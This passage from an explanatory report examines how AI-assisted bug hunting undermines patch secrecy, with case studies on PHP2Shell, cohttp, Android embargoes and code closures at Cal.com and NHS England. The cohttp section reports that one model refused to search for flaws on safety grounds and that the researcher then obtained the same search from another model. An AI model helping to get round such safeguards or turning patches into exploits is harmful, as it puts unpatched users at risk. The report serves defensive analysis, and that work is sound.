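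Hiding a fix by changing nearly all of a program makes the update larger, because vendors often send only the parts that have changed. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, lists network speed and the cost of data among the things that hinder installation. Slower downloads could therefore take back some of the time the vendor gained by hiding the fix.

In *Ghost Patches* (2017), Jeffrey Avery and Eugene Spafford tried combining a real fix with fake fixes for flaws that don't exist, so that an attacker has to analyse all of them to find the real one. In their prototype, the fakes made automated analysis take up to 14 times as long, with no significant effect on how fast the program ran. Even so, 14 times the slowest of Brumley and colleagues' runs in 2008 is only about an hour and a half.

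In *From Patches to Honey-Patches* (2014), Frederico Araujo and colleagues hide whether a server has been patched. Their patched server recognises an attempt to use the old flaw and passes the attacker to an unpatched decoy, where the attack appears to work. They built this into three widely used web servers with little loss of speed. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), a paper on defences against AI agents that hunt for flaws, notes that the defender can then watch the attacker and feed them false information. An attacker who has the software can still work out the flaw from the patch and test the exploit on their own machine, so a honey-patch doesn't delay the exploit. It only wastes the attacker's time later, when they attack a machine that already has the patch.

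*The defender's playbook for LLM-powered vulnerability discovery*, by Barracuda's security chief (Kjoelen, 2026), has since suggested two ways to disguise a fix. The language model that found a flaw could also rewrite the surrounding code, burying the real change in a larger one. Vendors could also publish two or three times as many advisories as they need, mixing purely cosmetic patches with real fixes. Kjoelen presents both as options with serious drawbacks rather than recommendations, and reports no tests of them.

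Xiao and colleagues spent roughly $120 on each proof of concept for a Windows patch. If Microsoft had published two decoys for each of the 21 real fixes, an attacker checking all of them at that price would have paid about $5,000 more, though a model may well spend longer on a decoy because it never finds anything. Every administrator would have had 63 advisories to read instead of 21, and Kjoelen expects customers to stop trusting the advisories. If a vendor instead buries a fix in extra code, its own engineers must review and maintain that code.

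PentesterLab doubts that a larger change still helps hide a fix. Maintainers used to mix fixes with renamed variables and moved code, which worked because most people would not read thousands of changed lines to find one. A language model can read them all. The company thinks misdirection has better prospects, such as releasing a fix as a performance improvement or a routine clean-up. Nobody seems to have tested this opinion either. The main evidence that a larger change can help is the very large Windows update that confused Akamai's system in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

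### How people and models read obfuscated code

Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Programmers use it mainly to protect trade secrets and to stop people cheating in games or copying software. *A Family of Experiments to Assess the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques* (Mariano Ceccato and colleagues, 2014) describes five controlled experiments in which students from four universities had to understand or attack two Java programs. They worked from code that a tool had reconstructed from the compiled files. Some got plain code and others got an obfuscated version.

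The researchers compared two techniques. One replaced meaningful names, such as "checkPassword", with meaningless ones. The other added opaque predicates, which are conditions that always have the same result but look as though they might not, so the reader wastes time on paths the program never takes. Renaming, the simpler technique, did more to stop the students from completing their attacks. This is encouraging for a vendor who ships only compiled files, because compiling usually removes many of the names anyway. But the students had limited time, and a professional attacker would persist for longer.

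Obfuscation has had mixed effects on language models. *The Code Barrier* (2025) tested 13 models, now well out of date, on code obfuscated in several ways, and they understood less of it as the obfuscation grew heavier. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested whether 15 models and two coding agents could find flaws in code that another language model had obfuscated. The obfuscation sometimes hurt their performance and sometimes improved it. A vendor who obfuscates a patch without testing it on current models may therefore make the flaw easier to find.

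Detection rates also depend on how researchers score the tests. In the second study, counting any report of a flaw as a success raised the rate a great deal. The gain was superficial, because a model can report a flaw without understanding the code, and an attacker needs to know what the flaw is and where it is.

Attackers can also check their guesses by running the program, which none of these reading tests measures. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* points out that obfuscated code must still behave like the original, so an agent can try an input and see what happens. Patches are even more exposed to this kind of testing, because a real fix has to change what the program does with a dangerous input. An attacker who has both versions can feed them the same input and compare the results. Disguising the patch can make a dangerous input take longer to find, but it can't hide the difference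 in behavior once the attacker tries that input.

The same paper describes newer methods designed specifically to confuse language models. They protect a chosen piece of code, so the defender has to know in advance which code needs protecting. This is a serious limitation for someone guarding against unknown flaws, but much less so for a vendor about to release a patch, who knows exactly which lines matter. A useful experiment would give a current model the fixes for a few dozen flaws, each in plain and disguised form, and record the hours and dollars spent on each version.

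### Fixes that nobody announces

A silent fix needs no special tools. The developer repairs the flaw, describes the change as something ordinary or doesn't describe it at all, and publishes no advisory. The Linux kernel's developers drew criticism for years for doing this. They held that a security fix is just another fix. In a conference talk, *Silent but Deadly*, Barber (2026) cited research showing that up to half of the security fixes in open-source projects come out this way, with no advisory and no CVE, the number that identifies a flaw in the main public catalogue.

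Releasing a fix silently works best when it is one of many changes. *From LLMs to Agents* (2025), a comparison of AI methods for spotting security patches, describes how such fixes get lost among new features and performance work, which delays users' updates. Attackers must search through the same changes, but they can now have a model read each one. Project Zero already regarded a public source patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even if nothing marks it as a security fix. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which presents a system that turns such patches into proofs of concept, found that having the fix without a written report is common in practice.

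Defenders can use the same tools, but unless someone runs them on every program an organisation uses, an urgent update may wait with the routine ones. Kjoelen puts the average time to fix a vulnerability at 252 days. With that average, the formula from the first section implies that delaying the exploit by three days protects about 1.2% of machines. If hiding what an update fixes makes the wait even slightly longer, the extra exposure of the other machines soon outweighs the gain.

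A fix is also harder to check when nobody says what it should do. Project Zero recalls several patches that were incomplete or introduced another flaw, and Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reported that a growing share of fixes later prove incomplete or possible to get round. An attacker who recognises an incomplete fix learns where to look for the remaining flaw. Outside researchers could warn the vendor, but only if they know there is a fix to examine.

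Hiding the purpose of a fix also creates a problem for the people who maintain older versions of a program. Projects usually fix a flaw first in the main branch, the copy of the code on which development continues, and somebody then has to port the fix to the versions that people actually run. A maintainer who doesn't recognise a change as a security fix has little reason to port it, and attackers can then use the public fix as a guide to a flaw that remains open in the release. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) introduces Nisimi's search for fixes that reached the main branch but never a release. Such gaps have gone from very hard to very easy to find.

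Kjoelen's compromise for smaller vendors is an advisory that tells users to update because a vulnerability exists but leaves out the description, the affected function and the proof of concept. Administrators at least learn that the update matters, but they can't rank it against others or test it. The advisory also tells attackers which release to examine.

Vendors can sometimes protect users without showing anyone new code. In her October post, Silvanovich describes feature flags, switches in a program that the vendor can flip from its own server. Apple used one in 2019 to turn off group calls in FaceTime after a serious flaw was discovered. Some vendors can use them to replace a risky media format with another, and Meta has put two versions of a video-calling library into one program so that it can switch between them. Vendors can test each setting beforehand, and the message that changes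 it is tiny, so it reaches users much faster than a patch. An attacker may learn which feature is at fault but gets no corrected code to compare with the old version. The vendor still has to write a proper fix later, and users may lose the feature in the meantime.

### Android fixes without the source

Android has the longest delay of this kind. Google writes security fixes for the operating system, and phone manufacturers then have to build them into their own versions. Google publishes the fixes in regular bulletins but shows them to manufacturers earlier under a confidentiality agreement. According to GrapheneOS, an independent, security-focused version of Android, manufacturers used to get the fixes one month ahead and could not release them early. Under terms that changed in 2025, they get the fixes up to three months ahead and may put them on phones immediately, as long as they don't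 publish the details or the source code before the embargo ends.

The fixes carry ordinary open-source licences, but GrapheneOS gets early access to them through a manufacturer, under a confidentiality agreement that stops it from publishing their source code. Its regular releases come with source, so in autumn 2025 it set up a separate channel of "security preview" builds for users who wanted the fixes sooner and were willing to go without the source. According to GrapheneOS (2025), the release of 25 September 2025 came out on the day the December fixes became final. By December, when those fixes became public, the preview builds already had fixes for March 2026. According to the release notes in GrapheneOS (2026), a build from 27 November 2026 carries patches through May 2027, so the lead seems to have grown well beyond three months.

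GrapheneOS uses this arrangement but objects to it. In September, GrapheneOS (2025) argued that the fixes would not stay secret, because someone at a manufacturer might leak the files, and even without a leak, an outsider could turn the parts written in Java and Kotlin back into source within an hour of a preview release. The project suggested that outside developers do this and submit the recovered fixes for its regular releases, which would defeat the embargo without GrapheneOS breaking it. It would prefer three-day embargoes to three-month ones.

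The preview builds are unusually easy to compare with the regular release. GrapheneOS told users who distrusted builds without source that the roughly 60 fixes are the only differences, so every change in the compiled code comes from one of them. It considers the builds reviewable for that reason and insists that comparing two releases is not particularly hard. Attackers targeting phones without the fixes can make the same comparison. In the Windows experiment, Mythos Preview started from a similar comparison of compiled files and built its exploits within hours, but Android's defences differ and nobody has published a comparable test on these builds.

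Until the first manufacturer ships a fix, secrecy protects every phone to the extent that it holds. After that, attackers have the compiled fix, and phones from slower manufacturers may stay vulnerable for months. Withholding the source then probably delays a capable attacker by hours or days. Independent developers without a partner have no right to see the source, so they must wait until the embargo ends to port the fix, unless they reverse-engineer it too.

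Slow manufacturers also prolong the secrecy. GrapheneOS (2025) reported that Google had made some fixes planned for December 2025 optional and deferred them to later months because manufacturers had trouble integrating, testing and shipping them. As a result, GrapheneOS's September builds listed flaws that were still missing from the public bulletin in December. Project Zero also found that finished fixes were slow to pass between companies, and it responded by announcing flaws earlier so that downstream companies would ask for the fixes. Android instead gave those companies more time, so everyone outside the agreement has to wait for the slowest of them.

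## PHP2Shell and cohttp: secret fixes in open-source software

Android's manufacturers share secret fixes under contract, but most open-source projects have no contracts and work in public. To keep a fix secret, they have to move the work somewhere private and trust everyone they tell. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. In 2026 its developers kept two critical flaws secret for ten weeks, but lost control of the secret in the last two days. The maintainers of cohttp, a much smaller library for building web servers in the language OCaml, posted their fix publicly while they were still discussing it. About ten minutes later, one of them saw what looked like attacks.

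### What PHP's developers knew in 2024

In 2024 the French security firm Quarkslab carried out the first outside audit of PHP's code in years. In February 2025, Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues (2025) removed the details of the security issues from their audit report until PHP had applied the fixes. That April, The PHP Foundation announced in *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) that the developers had addressed everything the audit identified.

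A related problem was still open. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer working on one of Quarkslab's findings in 2024 had noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory when a request used too much of it. The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit this but found no concrete way to do so. They drafted several fixes, but some would have broken existing programs, some would have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would have required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The security team decided by consensus and was afraid of choosing wrongly, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays several of PHP's developers, called this a structural failure.

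Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote that officials "took no action", a harsher account than the foundation's, which describes repeated attempts. Either way, the flaw was still there two years later. Outside finders normally set a deadline, as Project Zero does, but the team had found this flaw itself, and nobody outside knew enough to press for a fix. The CERIAS post warned owners against this kind of open-ended secret.

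### Ten weeks of secret work

Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that the memory problem would let someone without an account run code on a PHP server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause the same day. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, recalled in an interview (Barnes 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*) that Calif had emailed to ask for an urgent meeting and already had a small working exploit. On 24 August the cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to trigger the problem, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

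According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, the team opened a draft advisory on 27 August and a proposed fix on 25 September, and finished the fix on 18 October. The first proposal came about four weeks after the draft advisory, and reviewing and correcting it took about three more.

The fix for the memory problem was slow partly because it was so large. Daubois, who works on the security team, counts 390 changed files. Much of PHP's code relied on the old behaviour, and Dusch said that missing a single place would have meant another release. A count that also covered the second flaw, the four versions of PHP that received updates or the older versions would give a different total.

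The team used the same weeks to help others prepare. PHP's developers publish source code, but most servers run packages that Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat or Docker Hub build from it. These distributors needed the fix in advance so that their users could install it on the day of release. The team also helped adapt the fix for versions of PHP that it no longer supports, and OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies. Firewall vendors such as Cloudflare wrote rules to block the attack on sites that had not yet updated.

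By the end, close to 100 vendors were under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board. By CERT/CC's illustrative figures, a group that size would keep a secret about 90% of the time. But each vendor had to tell several staff so they could build and test packages, so the real risk of a leak was probably higher. Including fewer vendors would have left some users without a fix when the embargo ended.

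### The leak

The secret came out on Tuesday 20 October. According to Daubois, an anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News and soon vanished, but screenshots had already reached X and Mastodon. Somebody also leaked a picture of an exploit tool called PHP2Shell, credited to Calif. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and posted both catalogue numbers, while noting that everyone had agreed to wait until Thursday.

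Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the leak came one day before the scheduled date, while the foundation says two. The counts differ because PHP's developers moved the release from Thursday 22 October to Wednesday at 14:00 UTC after the leak. The catalogue numbers had started circulating at about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, so administrators knew for about 23 hours that their servers had a serious hole, with no official fix.

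They also got bad advice. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about how dangerous the flaws were but wrong about most of the details people needed to respond. The most repeated advice was to turn off one setting, which helped only against the second flaw. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's advisory listed first. Dusch checked several of the exploit screenshots on social media and found that the exploits worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

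A partial leak probably hurts defenders more than attackers, because an attacker with a vague description can keep guessing and testing, while an administrator needs the right instruction the first time. Many administrators disconnected their systems. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that Japanese banks also went offline.

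### Chainguard's early release

Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-built software with the latest fixes, published patched copies of PHP at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the official release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision the next day. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes his defence and the replies to it.

Lorenc says one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard found the same problem using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details on Saturday, confirmed that some of its findings matched, and helped test the fixes. By Tuesday night, Lorenc says, several vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits in use. He says Chainguard released early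 because it had found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort, much was already public, and attacks had begun. He also says disclosure guidelines permit early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that Chainguard made its builds available to everyone.

Adermann replied that nobody had confirmed an exploit. The vendors had reported "people probing, trying to exploit", but nobody had reported a success by the time PHP released the fix. He also said that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, whereas Lorenc said he notified the group immediately. Neither specified who was told or when.

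Barnes, who runs a PHP news site, sided with the foundation. He argues that if probing is enough to end an embargo, no embargo can last, because somebody is always probing. Distributors were still packaging their fixes, and Chainguard's images gave attackers a repaired copy of PHP to compare with the vulnerable one. Dusch, too, pointed out how quickly people can now turn a patch, or even a compiled program, into an exploit. Barnes also thinks a company should not change a shared plan alone.

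Lorenc's best argument is his first, that if a hint and a basic prompt were enough for Chainguard on Friday night, they could have been enough for an attacker on Tuesday, when the hints were public and more detailed. Waiting for a confirmed break-in would also mean waiting until somebody had been harmed. But the early release could help only people who already used Chainguard's images or could switch to them within six hours. Everyone else was as exposed as before, with the added risk that attackers could learn from the images. I know of no evidence that any did, so the practical harm may have been small.

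### What counted as an attack before the patch

Lorenc and Adermann disagree about whether an attempt counts as an attack, and press reports used the words loosely. Arghire (2026) uses "exploitation" in the headline, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, but "initial attempts" in the summary. Several companies recorded attempts before the fix, but they kept different kinds of records.

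Amazon's analysts found the earliest reported exploitation attempts, dating back to 17 October, three days before the public leak (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Somebody in the embargo group may have passed on the details or tested them carelessly, or an attacker may have found the flaw independently. The traffic may also have been unrelated and only looked like the attack once the analysts knew what to look for.

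OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the traffic that reached a set of decoy servers, which exist only to record attacks. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) does the same for a larger network of decoys, and CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) uses data from firewalls that protect real websites.

| Time (UTC) | Who saw it | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon | First attempts, before any public leak |
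| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq | Very large requests that fit one form of the attack, which OffSeq rates as less certain |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise | A scanner named after the flaw |
| 21 October, 10:37 | CrowdSec | A request that its firewall blocked |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP | Official release of the fix |
| 21 October, 16:21 | OffSeq | First requests containing a feature specific to the attack |

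OffSeq's last entry is the most useful, because its analysts checked their servers for earlier appearances of that feature and found none in the six weeks before 20 October. It is therefore very unlikely to be ordinary background traffic, but it arrived more than two hours after the fix.

GreyNoise saw the first scanner 55 minutes after Chainguard published its images. The images may not have prompted the scan, because the flaws' identifiers had been public for more than 17 hours by then, and someone can scan for PHP servers without knowing about the fix.

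None of these companies recorded a successful attack before the patch, and the foundation says its security team identified no working exploit in attackers' hands by the time of release. This supports Adermann's factual claim but doesn't prove that no server was compromised, because a careful attacker who already had a working exploit would avoid decoys.

### How much exploitation followed

Attempted attacks rose sharply after the fix came out. Cloudflare counted millions, according to Constantin, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. Dozens of experts told Greig no attempt had succeeded by 23 October and most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report, but Google's John Hultquist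 said attackers might already have begun on a small scale.

| Source | Period ending | Attempts or addresses | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeq | 22 October | 9 addresses | None possible on its simple decoys |
| CrowdSec | 25 October | 1,187 addresses | No mass exploitation |
| GreyNoise | 28 October | 414 addresses, 209,276 attempts | 2, both on its own decoys |

These counts don't conflict, because each company watches a different part of the internet and GreyNoise leaves out sources it considers harmless. GreyNoise's figures work out to an average of about 500 attempts per address, so a few attackers can make many attempts. CrowdSec saw about 130 new addresses a day from Friday to Sunday, with no sign of growth.

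Attackers eventually got the exploit to work. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that day. The two successful attacks that GreyNoise recorded both came from one address on 28 October. In November, Decipher's podcast *Outages, Patches, and 2Shell Hell* (2026) still cited GreyNoise data showing no mass exploitation.

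Attackers took about five days to get from the patch to a confirmed success. The source code and the advisory were public, so secrecy didn't cause the delay. Calif had a working exploit in August, but making one work reliably on servers that other people configured seems to have been hard. In the fast population from the first section, where 90% of machines get a patch within seven days, about 81% would have had it within five days. In the slow population, where reaching 90% takes 180 days, only about 6% would have.

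The embargo helped defenders in the period before the patch. If Calif had published everything on 11 August and attackers had still needed five days, servers would have faced a working exploit for 66 days with no fix. That is an upper limit, because PHP's developers would have hurried out a rougher fix and firewall rules would have stopped some attacks. Even so, the embargo probably gave defenders several extra weeks, and the leak took away about one day of preparation.

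### Other flaws that autumn

More PHP flaws became public after the 390-file fix. On 23 October the developers published an advisory about another flaw in a feature involved in the second PHP2Shell flaw. Dusch called it minor, and anyone who had followed Wednesday's advice about the setting was already safe. The catalogue site stack.watch lists a further PHP memory flaw from 19 November. An attacker can use it to crash some applications, but nobody has shown that it can give control of a server.

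The rest of the autumn's famous flaws were in other software. In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, Silcock (2026) counted eight incidents in about a week, including flaws in the code-hosting software GitLab and musl, a basic component of some Linux systems. In one, somebody posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat. By mid-November, Decipher's hosts were discussing named flaws in Java, the web server Nginx and the language Ruby. People often modelled the names on "PHP2Shell", but the flaws didn't necessarily share a cause.

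A fix without a security label can take months to reach users. The newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026) reported in *Brotli's "harmless" bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* that OpenAI found and fixed a flaw in Brotli, Google's widely used compression library, in February 2026. Nobody marked it as a security fix, so no release included it until October, when researchers realised that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. Within days, the maintainers of Python, curl and several other programs confirmed that they were affected. Anyone comparing versions of Brotli could have found the fix during those eight months. PHP's embargo made extra work for many more people, but when it ended, distributors had a fix ready to install.

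### cohttp: probes after ten minutes

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml, received a private report of a flaw in cohttp. Sapphire Livingstone had found the flaw with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. A visitor could make some web servers built with cohttp send files from outside the folder they were meant to share.

Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that, after some discussion with Livingstone, he opened the proposed fix in public without drawing attention to it, so that more people could check it. Such a review normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. But about ten minutes after he opened the fix, his own website received requests that tried the same kind of trick. He released the fixed version on 22 August, and the release note, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, credits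 three other developers with reviewing the change.

Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code and had reacted to his proposal. This is plausible, since the exploit_agent system that Google's analysts found was already reacting to patch announcements. One developer has also described a tool that watches changes to public projects and uses a recent language model to pick out hidden security fixes quite reliably. Madhavapeddy's own agent built a working exploit for a local server in under a minute, so ten minutes was long enough to build one.

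The timing is weak evidence, though, because the automated scans that reach almost every website often include requests of this kind. If his site normally gets ten of them a day, arriving at random, the chance of at least one in a given ten minutes is 1 − exp(−10 × 10/1440), or about 7%. The chance is 0.7% at one a day and 50% at 100 a day. Scanners usually send such requests in bursts, which makes a coincidence less likely for the same daily total. But he had just published a fix, so he was more likely to look at his logs and notice them.

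He wrote that the probes had the exact pattern of the bug, but that pattern is a standard one, so the match is less specific than it sounds. An attacker reacting to the proposal would also have needed to pick a site that ran cohttp, although a maintainer's own site is an obvious first guess. The report had already been in a private Slack channel for some days, so even a real attacker might have learned of the flaw there.

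He could answer much of this from his server logs. If the same requests had arrived every day in July, the ten-minute timing is not evidence that the proposal caused them. If they had never arrived before, as with the PHP2Shell feature on OffSeq's decoys, the proposal or an earlier leak very probably caused them. He did not publish that comparison. A cleaner experiment would be to propose harmless fixes at random times on a test project and see whether matching probes follow.

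Some Linux developers compromise between PHP's secrecy and cohttp's openness. They tell a closed list of security engineers how serious a flaw is, and fix it in public without explaining why. Hyunwoo Kim followed this procedure after realising that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. Somebody outside the list noticed the change, worked out what it meant and said so publicly, and the engineers treated the embargo as over. Unlike the cohttp probes, this is a clear case of someone discovering a secret flaw from its public fix, though the secret became public through that person's announcement.

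### Whether a rumour is enough

Madhavapeddy also argues more broadly, without relying on the probes, that an embargo protects a secret's details, but an AI agent now needs only a rough direction to find them. A question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten branch could be enough. He tested this by asking models to look for the general type of problem in the affected code. Claude Fable refused because its safeguards block such work, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws.

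This was a detailed rumour, since it included both where to look and what to look for. Madhavapeddy also cites the 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, but their agent did well only with the full public description of each flaw, so the study is weak evidence about vague hints. Chainguard's experience with PHP is closer to what he means. According to Lorenc, the company was told only that something was coming in PHP, which has far more code than cohttp, and found the flaw by the end of the night.

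Calif, the security firm that found PHP2Shell, had described a related effect in June. Coopersmith (2026) passed its post on to an open-source security mailing list in *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora*. Calif's researchers wrote that public fixes to two web servers disclosed the flaw directly, and that any capable model could turn those fixes into an exploit. They had used the fixes to find the same weakness in three other products, from Microsoft and others. A public fix to one program can therefore put another at risk if its maintainers don't know about the flaw.

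Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found Madhavapeddy's argument alarming and agreed that open-source projects need new processes. Schneier (2026) relayed both posts in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. One of his readers argued that any embargo notice vague enough to be safe would be too vague to be useful. Even a private warning might give the flaw away, because outsiders can see developers suddenly change what they are working on. Another reader thought that AI helped attackers and defenders equally, but that defenders still had to protect everything while an attacker needed only one hole.

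Other programmers disagreed about what was new. One replied that security researchers have always worked backwards from patches and overheard remarks, and that language models have mainly made this easy enough to use against unimportant targets. Another pointed out that a model told to find a flaw may find one even if somebody invented the rumour. If so, the rumour's main effect is to make someone look, and keeping quiet protects only the projects that nobody is examining. A third thought discovery was the smaller problem, because hardly anyone installs an update within ten minutes, and installing every update automatically lets in any that an attacker has tampered with.

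The PHP case counts against the strongest version of the claim. Almost 100 vendors kept a secret for weeks, and nobody recorded a successful attack in the 23 hours between the public rumour and the fix. A specialist company with good tools needed only a hint, but that apparently wasn't enough for the attackers reading the screenshots.

Madhavapeddy's remedies include developing fixes in private, releasing continuously, and having network companies block attacks before users update. Each adds work for maintainers who are already overloaded. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, wrote in a Hacker News comment quoted by Willison that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026, about three-quarters of which contained something worth examining. PHP's team has published 15 vulnerabilities since 1 July and dealt with more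 than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. With a long embargo, maintainers must also keep more unfinished fixes separate from the main code at once.

### How often two people find the same flaw

An embargo relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often someone does. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a private stock of zero-days within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in widely used software, including browsers, and put the yearly rate at roughly 15% to 20%. The studies covered different kinds of flaw, and both came before language models could search code.

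If the chance of rediscovery is the same every week, a yearly rate r implies a chance over ten weeks of

1 − (1 − r)^(10/52)

The chance of someone else finding the bug within ten weeks is about 1% at an annual rediscovery rate of 5.7%, about 3% at 15%, and about 4% at 20%. On those figures, PHP's team could have expected to keep its secret for ten weeks with little risk.

Instead, the same root cause turned up twice on the first day. If Calif and OpenAI found it independently, that is hard to reconcile with the old rates. An even chance of rediscovery within ten weeks would require a yearly rate of about 97%. Chainguard's find on 16 October is another case, but Chainguard had a tip, so it doesn't measure how often people rediscover a flaw they have heard nothing about.

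PHP is a poor basis for estimating a new rate because it is only one case, and it attracted attention partly because two finders reported the same flaw. It is also among the most examined programs, and several teams were auditing it at the same time. Calif was working within OpenAI's own programme, so the two teams may have used the same models or similar instructions, in which case their reports would effectively be one discovery. The foundation calls OpenAI's report independent but doesn't describe how either team worked.

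Shared tools would not make the result reassuring, however, because many people pointing the same few models at the same code will tend to find the same flaws, and some of those people will be attackers. The old rates reflect human researchers who had different habits and interests and looked at different parts of a program. PHP's security team already groups reports that share a root cause, so it could publish how often two finders report the same flaw and how many days apart. Those figures would give other projects a much better idea of how long an embargo can safely last.

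## Closing source code because of AI

An embargo hides one flaw for a few weeks, but in 2026 two organisations hid their source code so that attackers could not analyse it with AI tools. Cal.com, which makes software for scheduling meetings, closed the source code of its commercial service in April. NHS England, which runs England's health service, began making its public code private in May. Both were trying to hide designs that had been public for years.

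### What Cal.com closed

In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, company co-founder Bailey Pumfleet (2026) announced on 14 April that Cal.com would close its source code after five years of open source, and gave security as the only reason. Pumfleet wrote that finding a way into a program used to take a skilled person a great deal of time, but an attacker can now have an AI scan open code systematically. He compared publishing the code to handing out "the blueprints to the vault". He added that rival AI scanning services each find different flaws, so it is hard to know when a program is safe.

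Cal.com kept one version, Cal.diy, open for hobbyists under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. But It's FOSS, a Linux news site, pointed out that the commercial program already differed from the public code, and Cal.com had rewritten the parts that handle logins and customer data. Old copies are therefore a poor guide to the most sensitive parts of the service, which makes the closure more effective than it would be for unchanged code. It also means the public code was already an inaccurate guide before the closure.

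Pumfleet did not report any attack that had started from the public code. The announcement's only example was a 27-year-old flaw that an AI had found in an open operating system. It's FOSS identified the system as OpenBSD and the AI as Claude Mythos, and reported that the developers have since fixed the flaw, so the example works equally well as an argument for staying open. The announcement ended by expressing hope of returning to open source one day, but gave no date. FOSS Force reported that Pumfleet wrote "Open source is dead" on LinkedIn the next day.

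### What NHS England closed

The NHS closure followed a warning from Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, who runs the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that had early access to Claude Mythos. According to HSJ (2026), a magazine for health service managers, Harbuz told NHS England that the model had found flaws in open-source software the NHS uses. The flaws were not unique to the NHS, but could seriously affect its public services.

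On 29 April NHS England told staff to make every code repository (the online folder that holds a program and its history) private by default from 11 May, according to guidance quoted in Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Teams that wanted to keep a repository public had to declare this by 6 May, show an "explicit and exceptional need" and get formal approval from an engineering board. The stated worry was that advanced AI models can take in code at scale, along with clues about how systems fit together. A spokesperson said NHS England was "temporarily restricting access to some NHS England source code" while it assessed AI models.

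Harbuz told HSJ that restricting access would not improve security. If the flaws were in components that other people publish, closing NHS England's own code would at most hide which components it uses. The security consultant Saif Abed called the closure a sensible temporary step, but expected a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to follow.

In OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), Sal Kimmich and Simon John wrote that they had still found no published threat model by September. They reported that estimates of the number of repositories closed by 17 May ranged from nearly 200 to over 850, and that independent researchers had already archived the affected code. Terence Eden, who once led work on open technology for the NHS, wrote in *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (2026) that he had helped to back up every NHS repository. He later added on his blog, shkspr.mobi,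 that anyone could see which ones the NHS had tried to hide. The *nhsx mirror* on GitHub also holds public copies of code from NHSX, a former NHS digital unit, and a tool for copying the work of organisations that sometimes take repositories down.

On 14 May the Government Digital Service and the UK's science and technology department published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, which tells departments to keep code open by default. It says a team that wants an exception should write a short threat model explaining who the attacker is, what they would gain from publication and how harm could realistically follow. The team should also renew the exception periodically.

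NHS England did not change course. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) reported on 23 November that at least 152 more repositories across four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from their public addresses since the beginning of September. About a third of the organisations' repositories had gone since May, including code for vaccinations and screening and code that produces health statistics. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for public code, and the count may include repositories that teams moved or retired for other reasons. Even so, a temporary measure had lasted more than six months and was still expanding.

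### Anderson's equivalence argument

Supporters of open source argue that more readers find more flaws, while opponents reply that some of those readers are attackers. In the 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that the two effects cancel under ideal conditions. He based this on a model that engineers use to predict how reliable software becomes with testing.

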